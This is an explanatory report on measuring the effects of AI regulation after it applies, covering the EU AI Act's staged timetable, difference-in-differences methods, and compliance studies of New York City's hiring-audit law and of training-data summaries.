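# Measuring the real effects of AI regulation after it takes effect

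## What AI laws require, from when, and what counts as an effect

Retrospective evaluation of regulation is the study of what a rule has changed since it began to apply, whereas the impact assessment that officials write beforehand is a forecast. For artificial intelligence, the field is young because the laws are new. The main case so far is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for those who sell AI in the EU or use it there in their work. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages until August 2028. In December 2026, authorities can already punish breaches of some parts, but the most demanding part does not apply yet, so nobody can yet measure the effect of the Act as a whole.

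### The rules, and who bears them

Most duties fall on providers, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under their own name. Lighter duties fall on deployers, who use a system in their professional work. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, the hospital is the deployer and the company that makes the tool is the provider. The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world who sell into the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also applies to a foreign firm that sells nothing in the EU if people there use the output of its system.

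The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans were in the original law. In 2026, legislators added the ninth, which covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

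High-risk systems stay legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The provider has to manage the system's risks, demonstrate before sale that it meets the Act's requirements (a "conformity assessment"), attach the CE mark that toys and medical devices also carry, and keep monitoring the system afterwards. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal introduction to the Act, deployers must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it if they are public authorities or will use it to rate people's credit or price their insurance.

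The transparency rules, in Article 50, cover a much wider set of everyday products. Chatbots must tell users that they are not human. Deepfakes need a visible label, and AI-generated content needs marks that software can detect. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) says the rules also cover AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because one model can be used in many different systems. Providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A few models are capable or widespread enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission, their providers must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report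 serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Most AI falls outside all of these groups and carries almost no duties under the Act.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how several authorities share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities handle most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. So the AI Office oversees a chatbot built by the maker of its underlying model, while a national authority oversees a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. The national authorities have strong powers on paper, including access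 to a provider's data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*. The maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Member states had to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reported that seven months later, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 states. The list is a crude indicator, since an office can exist without appearing on it or appear on it without having staff, but it suggests that for a good while few people were available to enforce most of the Act.

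### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Older guides to the Act give the wrong dates for high-risk systems because the EU postponed those rules in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Secondary sources disagree about when the EU adopted that law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in a version from October 2026, gives 29 May 2026, but the Official Journal, the authoritative record, gives later dates. According to the text printed there, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed on 8 July. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have started. Firms that prepared early had therefore spent money to meet a deadline that was then postponed.

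The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the main dates as they now stand:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans; a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, of the bans and of the general-purpose duties |
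| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; the marking duty for content generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The standards matter because a provider who follows an official one is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, each firm has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate risk management. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. By October 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service could cite one published standard, on quality management. Evaluators can use the postponement as a natural experiment in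 which an expected rule did not take effect on schedule.

Some products are exempt after these dates or have later deadlines. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold before that date is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported a 2027 deadline for general-purpose models from before August 2025. Anyone who compares the systems on sale just before and just after December 2027 will therefore be comparing two groups of mostly exempt systems.

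The amendment also changed what the Act requires. The original Article 4 obliged firms to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, while the new version obliges them to take measures that support it. The amendment also moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own sectoral law. Researchers whose study covers both 2025 and 2027 have to state which version of the law they are evaluating.

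### The GDPR as precedent

Because so little of the AI Act is in operation, the best evidence on the effects of a law of this kind comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and has enforced since 25 May 2018. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews what economists have learned from it. The GDPR covers all data that relate to a person. It gives EU residents rights to see, correct, delete and move their data, and it requires firms to have a legal basis for processing data, such as consent or a contract, to process as little as possible, and to report data breaches within 72 hours. National data protection authorities can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. The GDPR is the closest precedent because it combines most of the features that will make the AI Act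 hard to evaluate: it covers the whole EU and many foreign firms, two years passed between adoption and enforcement, and national regulators differ in resources. It is also old enough that researchers have compared outcomes before and after it took effect.

The analogy between the GDPR and the AI Act has an important weakness, because the two laws govern different things. The GDPR governs data processing, which goes on in nearly every firm every day, and enforcement began everywhere on the same date, so researchers can look for a break in firms' behaviour around May 2018. The high-risk part of the AI Act comes out of product-safety law and governs a product when someone puts it on the market. Its effects would more plausibly come gradually, as new designs replace exempt ones, and one of the larger effects could be products that nobody launches, which would not appear in sales data. The GDPR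 studies are a good guide to where effects turn up and to the mistakes researchers make in measuring them, but their estimates are not forecasts for the AI Act.

### Effects and counterfactuals

The effect of a law is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Economists call the second of these the counterfactual. If Y(1) is an outcome with the law, such as investment in AI firms, and Y(0) is the same outcome in the same place and year without the law, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes Y(0) for a group under the law, so the evaluator has to estimate it. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* calls this "the most demanding aspect" of the work.

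Comparing the years before and after a law is not enough to show its effect, especially with AI, where almost everything one might measure was already rising. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) designs an evaluation of India's new data law, whose start coincides with the spread of generative AI through Indian firms. To separate the two effects, it looks for comparison firms that experienced the technology without the regulation.

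The standard way to use such a comparison is difference-in-differences. The evaluator takes the change in the regulated group and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same period:

estimated effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose AI start-ups in the EU raised 100 units of capital in the year before a rule and 110 in the year after, while comparable start-ups elsewhere went from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the rule is (110 − 100) − (130 − 100), or minus 20. The estimate is negative even though EU investment grew, because it is based on the assumption that EU investment would also have risen by 30, to 130, without the rule.

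The estimate depends on that 130, which rests on the parallel trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, defines this as the assumption that the average outcomes of the two groups would have evolved in parallel without the treatment. The groups can still start at different levels. If EU start-ups would have reached only 112 without the rule, because venture capital was scarcer there for unrelated reasons, the true effect is 110 − 112, or −2. The other 18 units of the estimated effect are an error, because they come from the scarcer venture capital rather than the law.

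More data from the EU cannot show which figure is right, since 112 and 130 are both claims about what would have happened that year without the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the assumption as testable on data from before the law, which overstates what those data can show. If the two groups moved apart in those earlier years, the comparison is less believable. If they moved together, it is more believable, but something other than the law could still affect only one group in the year the rule starts.

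The formula also requires a baseline and a comparison group that the law has not affected. When firms react before a rule applies, the baseline already includes part of the effect. The comparison group is also partly affected if the law changes what firms outside the EU do. Johnson counts this second problem among the main obstacles in GDPR research, because many international firms rolled out their compliance worldwide.

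The choice of scale can also change the estimated effect, and even its sign. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, points out that trends can be parallel in an outcome but not in its logarithm, which roughly means parallel in euros but not in percentages. In the example above this makes no difference, because both groups start at 100. Suppose instead that the comparison group starts at 50 and grows to 58, while the EU still goes from 100 to 110. In absolute terms, the EU gained 10 and the comparison group 8, so the law seems to have added 2. In percentage terms, the comparison group grew by 16 per cent, so the EU should have reached 116, and the law seems to have lowered the outcome by 6. An evaluator has to justify the choice of scale on its merits, preferably before seeing which answer it gives.

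### From legal text to outcome

There is a further choice to make: an effect on what? A law works, if it works, through a chain of steps:

legal text → enforcement → compliance → changed products → costs and harms

Researchers can measure any of these steps, but each can fail separately, and there are already examples of failure at most of them. Researchers who measure an early step because the data are easy to get therefore can't assume that the last one followed.

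The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone over them until August 2026. A study of the year in between would have measured the effects of duties that the Commission could not yet enforce.

Evaluators also cannot infer from enforcement how many firms comply, because few fines could mean either that firms obey or that the regulator is idle. Johnson reports that compliance with the GDPR varied by industry, firm size, country and over time, and that foreign firms with EU customers sometimes complied more fully than EU firms. That may be because fines depend on global revenue, so they can be large relative to EU revenue for a firm that earns most of its money elsewhere.

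A company can also comply without changing its product. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) describes how large AI companies responded to the rules that took effect in August 2026. OpenAI said it was publishing summaries of its training data and embedding signals of origin in its output, while Microsoft changed its internal governance and risk management. Both responses count as compliance and cost money, but users could encounter only OpenAI's. Product changes may also be temporary. After the GDPR, websites cut their use of outside data vendors, but Johnson's review calls that reduction short-lived.

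The last step is the hardest to infer from the ones before it. Suppose every large provider marks its AI-generated images, and fraudsters switch to a model that leaves no marks. A survey of the large providers would show full compliance and changed products, but people would still lose as much money to fake images as before.

Coglianese argues in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* that the best indicators will almost always be those that measure the problem the rule was meant to solve. That is right for judging whether a law was worth having, but outcomes alone don't show why a law worked or failed. If deepfake fraud has not fallen, perhaps labels do not deter fraud, which would be a reason to change the law. Or perhaps hardly anyone attached labels because no authority was checking, which would be a reason to hire inspectors. We can distinguish these explanations only by measuring the earlier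 links, such as enforcement and compliance.

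## Measuring whether firms comply and authorities enforce

An evaluator should measure compliance before outcomes, because compliance is cheaper to measure and knowing it helps explain a finding of no effect. Suppose a city makes employers test their hiring software for bias. If hardly any comply, a large study of whom they hire will probably find no effect, and the evaluator still won't know whether the tests would have worked.

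### New York City's hiring law

The best-documented case is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which has applied since July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare each year how the tools treat people of different sexes and races. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tools. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. It relies on publicity to give employers a reason to choose fairer tools, since candidates can avoid employers with bad results.

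In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked how many employers had published anything. They started mainly with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates and added some large internship providers. They then removed employers far from New York and drew 391 at random. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

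The researchers told the students to record anything that might count and then removed the false hits. Only 31 per cent of the records marked as possible audit reports were audit reports. The team also had Consumer Reports email the employers to ask about missed documents. Of the 26 that replied, two supplied an audit report that the search had not found.

Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Only 11 had posted both. The rates were similar among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, of which 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

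### Null compliance

The study does not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because some may not have been covered by it. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and an outsider cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

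Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be waiting for an auditor, or have a finished audit that its lawyers advised it not to post. It may have sent the notice by email, or posted the documents where nobody finds them. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

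We can still put bounds on the compliance rate. If posting an audit report counts as compliance, the rate is 18 divided by the number of employers in scope. That is 4.6 per cent if all 391 employers were in scope, and 100 per cent if only the 18 that posted a report were. Having more students search more websites would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how many employers are in scope. An evaluator would need a separate source on which employers use which tools and how, such as vendors' customer lists or a confidential survey of recruiters.

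In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. This gap makes widespread non-compliance more plausible, but using such software does not by itself put a company in scope, because it can store applications without ranking anyone.

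### What the published audits contain

Researchers might be able to use the published audits to see whether hiring tools became less biased. The main statistic in the audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

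Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. The published audits are probably a favourable selection, although the tools may simply have been fair. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it, since a ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fines. A rise in the average published ratio could therefore simply mean that more employers were hiding bad results.

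Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is less favourable partly because it counts audits rather than single ratios, and an audit is included even if only one of its many ratios is low.

They also found that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, sometimes of most of them. To see how much this matters, they calculated the selection rate a group would have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. If x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

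selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose 20 applicants of unknown sex join the example above. If all 20 are women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women is 40/120 and their impact ratio falls to 0.67. If all 20 are women and the tool selected them, the rate is 60/120 and the ratio is 1. Among the published ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could do this calculation, 70 per cent could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

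Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16 per cent of the reports did. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit could satisfy a checklist but contained no information about how the tool treats people.

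### Checking the authority

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of those calls never reached the department. The low number of complaints is therefore not good evidence that employers complied.

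The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the published audits of 32 companies that the agency had already reviewed. The agency had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real, the agency had caught at most one in 17. However, nobody has established how many were real. The agency declined to investigate them all fully, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

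The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every one of them had already published something. The 17 potential problems were found among the companies that were most visibly complying, and the figure doesn't cover employers that published no audit. It also doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies had problems, because one company can have several.

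The agency replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints or to research why it received so few complaints. Without doing either, it is unlikely to find widespread non-compliance even if it exists, so the fact that it has seen none is weak evidence that firms comply.

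### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content, in Article 53(1)(d), is easier to study than New York's audit requirement because its scope depends less on how a company describes its own practices. It also covers free and open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a provider releases a new general-purpose model without a summary, that is much stronger evidence of a breach than a missing audit in New York.

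In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026) searched for AI providers' public summaries of training content. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the Commission's template without claiming to follow it.

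Measured compliance depends on what counts as a summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google included brief passages on training data in the documents that accompanied GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Neither passage came close to the detail that the template requires, but a researcher who checked only whether a company had published anything about its training data would have recorded both as compliant.

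A study should score the presence, completeness and usefulness of a disclosure separately. A photographer may want to know whether a model learned from her website. The provider may have published a summary of the training data and filled in the field for web data with "Common Crawl", a public archive of web pages. But Common Crawl has many versions, collected at different times, and the photographer cannot look up whether her site is in the one used if the summary doesn't name it.

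Blankvoort and colleagues built a scoring system with 242 items. An assessor gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, weights it by importance, and averages the results into separate scores for transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33 and 25 per cent.

These scores measure quality, not legal compliance. The researchers counted the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who do more than the minimum, so a provider can lose points without breaking the law. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a provider disclosed much. Bria AI got good grades for a model trained only on licensed data, and the template calls for relatively little information about such data. The usefulness score measures how easy a summary is to find and understand,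 but not whether anyone managed to enforce a right with it.

The scores also depend on judgment. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but someone who sees a colleague's score first is likely to be biased towards it. Having two people score each document separately and then compare their scores would be a stronger test.

No score of this kind can show that a summary is true. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that such statements are extremely hard to verify from the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it. Verifying them would require access to the training data, or at least a way to check whether it contains a given document.

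The number of summaries grew quickly once the Commission could impose fines. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, counted 39 on 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. The number of summaries doubled, but the share of models with one fell from 66 per cent (39 of 59) to 63 per cent (80 of 126). These shares are rough, because the 80 include Microsoft models from 2023 and 2024 that do not need a summary until 2027, and the count of 46 missing summaries is preliminary.

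The quality of the summaries did not keep up with their number. OpenAI's summaries mostly received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's mostly received a C and a D+. Small European providers received the top grades. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had said which websites it crawls, although the template asks for this.

A milder version of null compliance occurs here too. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is only a modified Luna, it may not need its own summary. Outsiders don't know how the two models are related, so they cannot be sure that the missing summary is a breach.

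Unlike the public, the AI Office can formally request information from model providers. It sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Evaluators should record such requests alongside fines, since the requests show that an authority is active long before it punishes anyone.

### California's AB 2013

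California's law on training data, AB 2013, is a useful comparison because it covers several of the same companies. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their website, but supplies no template. The law names no enforcement agency, so the state's attorney general will probably enforce it under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

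Shen and colleagues examined what companies had posted when the law took effect in early 2026. OpenAI posted a short document listing broad types of source, such as public, partner and user data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it conceded that the data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic posted the most detailed disclosure and tried to address every item in the law. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. The researchers judged that none of the disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

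At about the time Blankvoort and colleagues could find no EU summary from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, all three had posted something under California's law. Stronger enforcement is unlikely to explain the difference, since California had no dedicated enforcer and the Commission could not yet impose fines. A more likely reason is that California requires less. A study that checked only whether companies had posted something would have ranked California's law as more successful, even though the main difference was probably that it was easier to satisfy.

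### How to run a compliance study

The first step is to identify which firms a duty covers, using facts that an outsider can observe. This is easy for some duties, such as telling users that a chatbot is not human, because a researcher can check a company's website for a chatbot. When coverage depends on a firm's internal practices, as in New York, the researcher needs information from the firms or from an authority that can demand it. Without that information, the study should report bounds on the compliance rate instead of a single figure.

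The sample should come from a list that doesn't depend on compliance, such as a business register or a list of all models released after a certain date. The Comptroller's staff worked from a list of companies that had published audits, so their sample could not include a company that ignored the law. The Cornell list avoids that problem but overrepresents employers of graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

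Next, the researchers test each firm as the intended user would, with a fixed time limit and written rules on what counts. They should save a dated copy of everything. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers should code "not found after 30 minutes" separately from "in breach". If a disclosure is meant to help people decide something, the researchers can give it to some of those people and see whether they can use it to answer a relevant question.

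Researchers also need to test the authority, which they can do by submitting test complaints, as the Comptroller's staff did, and by having independent experts repeat a sample of its inspections. Counts of staff, inspections, requests and fines also help, particularly in the EU, where national regulators may differ in strictness. But these counts measure the authority's activity, not how many breaches it misses.

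To check the results, a second assessor should score at least part of the sample without seeing the first scores, and firms should have a chance to correct errors. If a firm replies that the law doesn't apply to it, researchers should investigate that claim before removing the firm from the denominator.

Researchers have to repeat the study with the same firms and the same rules, ideally starting before the law applies, because compliance can fade. Websites cut their use of trackers after the GDPR, for example, but later restored it. New York's law requires a new audit every year a tool is in use, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, so researchers should also ask whether employers still use it.

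### From the effect of the law to the effect of complying

Compliance data also help to interpret an estimate of the law's effect on outcomes. A comparison of covered and uncovered firms gives the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being subject to the law, whether or not a firm complies. That is the right figure for judging the law as it actually operates. A legislator who is thinking about stricter enforcement may also want to know what compliance does for the firms that comply because of the law. Under certain conditions, the evaluator can calculate this by dividing:

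effect of complying = intention-to-treat effect / rise in compliance caused by the law

Suppose that before a law on hiring audits, 10 per cent of employers in a city already audited their tools. Afterwards 30 per cent do, while the share in a comparable city stays at 10 per cent. The share of interviews that go to minority candidates rises by 1 percentage point relative to the other city. The law led a fifth of employers to start auditing, so an average rise of 1 point across all employers implies that complying raised the share by 1/0.20, or 5 percentage points, at those that changed. Dividing by 0.30, the total share that complies, would understate the effect, because a third of those employers would have audited anyway.

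An evaluator can estimate the effect of an audit by dividing the change in outcomes by the rise in the share of firms audited, provided both are measured across the same group of firms. This partly gets around null compliance, where a missing audit may mean either that a firm broke the law or that the law didn't apply to it. If the outcome data cover all 391 employers in a sample, the evaluator can divide by the rise in audits among all 391 without knowing which were in scope. But the evaluator still has to count audits that employers carried out and did not publish. If outcomes change by 1 point on average and the share of employers audited rises by 20 percentage points, the estimated effect of an audit is 5 points. Researchers who see a rise of only 10 percentage points will report an effect of 10 points instead.

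The division is valid only if the law changes the outcome solely through the kind of compliance the researchers measured. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. If that changed whom it hired, the law caused the change but auditing did not, and dividing would wrongly attribute the change to the employers that ran audits. The same error occurs if a law leads firms to withdraw products, or makes them more careful even though they skip the paperwork.

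Another condition is that the law must not make any firm do less of what it requires. A company that used to publish its bias tests voluntarily might stop once a published result can be used against it in court. Suppose 25 per cent of firms start publishing and 5 per cent stop. The net rise is 20 percentage points, but the intention-to-treat effect combines the gains from starting with the losses from stopping. If starting to publish improves the outcome by 2 points and stopping worsens it by 10, the two cancel out (0.25 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 0), and the formula gives an effect of zero even though publishing improves the outcome at every firm that does it.

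Even where these conditions hold, the result applies only to firms that complied because of the law. The effect could differ in firms that still refuse to comply, which may have more biased tools or less capable staff. If the law barely changed compliance, dividing the intention-to-treat effect by that small change magnifies any error. For example, if the intention-to-treat effect is 1 point, give or take 1, and compliance rose by 2 percentage points, the estimated effect of complying is 50 points, give or take 50.

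## Choosing the date from which effects are counted

A before-and-after comparison needs a date that separates before from after. For the AI Act, an evaluator could defend several:

| Date | Event | Who is likely to react |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | Investors |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on the main content | Investors, large firms |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Firms that wait for a final text |
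| February 2025 to August 2028 | Duties start to apply, in stages | Product teams |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models | Firms that wait until a breach costs money |

There were signs that the proposal was coming. In Brighteye Ventures' *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Act, dates the Commission's decision to regulate AI to 2019 and its first discussion paper to February 2020. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* lists five rounds of negotiation between June and December 2023. Firms that prepared early therefore did so for a law whose content could still change for more than two and a half years after the proposal.

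### Which outcome responds to which date

Share prices move first, because investors trade on what they expect. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an IMF working paper, examines stock returns around the April 2021 proposal. Firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster AI hiring earned higher returns, especially where high-risk AI was involved. The paper attributes this to experience with EU rules, which helps a firm cope with a new one. A study of share prices around August 2026 would miss this reaction, since prices had long included investors' expectations of the Act. However, share prices reflect only what investors thought the law would do.

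Cornerstone Research's *The EU AI Act* analysed about 135,000 posts on X about the Act and found that they peaked in June and December 2023, more than two years after the Act was proposed in April 2021. The proposal date may therefore be too early for outcomes that depend on people who don't follow EU politics, since the wider public noticed the Act later.

Product teams work towards deadlines, since a redesign costs money and finishing it years early brings little benefit. Large firms tend to start sooner. In interviews reported in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Early Feasibility Studies for Digital Health Technologies*, larger companies had already formed teams to comply with the AI Act, while smaller ones worried that they lacked the resources. TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a survey from February 2026 in which 58 per cent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays because of regulation.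 The AI Act's high-risk rules did not apply yet, so any delays they caused were a reaction to a future deadline. The survey comes from ACT, a trade association of app developers with an interest in lighter rules. Its "regulation" also includes older laws such as the GDPR.

A deadline helps a product team only if the team knows what it has to do by then. Most of the technical standards for high-risk AI, which the Commission requested in May 2023, are still missing. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) describes developers of medical AI who face duties before the guidance and tools for meeting them exist. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission refers providers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption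 of compliance that following a standard would.

Until the relevant standard is published, a firm can wait, or it can build to its own guess and risk doing the work twice. In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), written while the postponement of the high-risk rules was still a proposal, Funcas expected the delay to give firms a clearer path to compliance. If an evaluator finds that high-risk products did not change in 2025, their makers may have been waiting for standards. The date the relevant standard was published may therefore be a better starting point for measuring design changes than any date in the Act.

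Some firms comply only once a breach can cost them money. The duty to publish training-data summaries began to apply in August 2025, but the summaries became common only around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. A study that compared the months just before and after August 2025 would have found almost no effect.

If the date does not fit the outcome, the result can be hard to believe. *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis at Central European University, compares France with the United Kingdom and counts the Act's effects from 2024. It finds that the share of businesses using AI is 35 percentage points lower where there is an AI law. Yet none of the Act's duties applied before February 2025, and most firms that merely use AI have almost no duties under it even now. Nearly all of the effect would therefore have to come from firms that gave up on AI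 before any duties applied to them. Because the thesis compares only two countries, anything else that changed in France but not in the United Kingdom also counts as an effect of the law. Ion also advises caution, because the Act was so new.

### How anticipation biases the estimate

Anticipation occurs when people change their behaviour before a rule applies because they expect the rule. This biases the baseline, and the direction of the error depends on how their behaviour changes.

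Suppose firms in a comparison region launch 100 AI products a year, and firms in the EU would do the same without the law. The law applies from the start of year 0. In the first scenario, EU firms become cautious a year before that. In the second, they rush to launch before the deadline because products already on the market are exempt, as they are under the AI Act.

| Launches | Year −3 | Year −2 | Year −1 | Year 0 | Year 1 |
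|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison region | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| EU, firms hold back | 100 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| EU, firms rush | 100 | 100 | 115 | 80 | 95 |

In the first scenario, the law reduces EU launches by 20 a year once it applies. An evaluator who uses year −1 as the baseline gets (80 − 90) − (100 − 100), or −10, which is half the true effect. Using year −2 gives the correct figure of −20.

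In the second scenario, the law prevents 5 launches a year, and firms also move 15 launches from year 0 to year −1. Comparing year 0 with year −1 gives −35, seven times the lasting effect. Moving the baseline back to year −2 still gives −20, because year 0 lacks the launches that firms brought forward. Comparing year 1 with year −2 gives the lasting effect of −5.

The usual remedy is to use a baseline from before anyone expected the law and leave out the transition period. For the high-risk rules, this would mean comparing the period before April 2021 with the period after December 2027. Between those dates, ChatGPT appeared, interest rates rose sharply and Russia invaded Ukraine. A longer gap makes it less plausible that the EU and the comparison region would have developed in parallel without the law. An early baseline reduces the error from anticipation but increases the error from other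 events.

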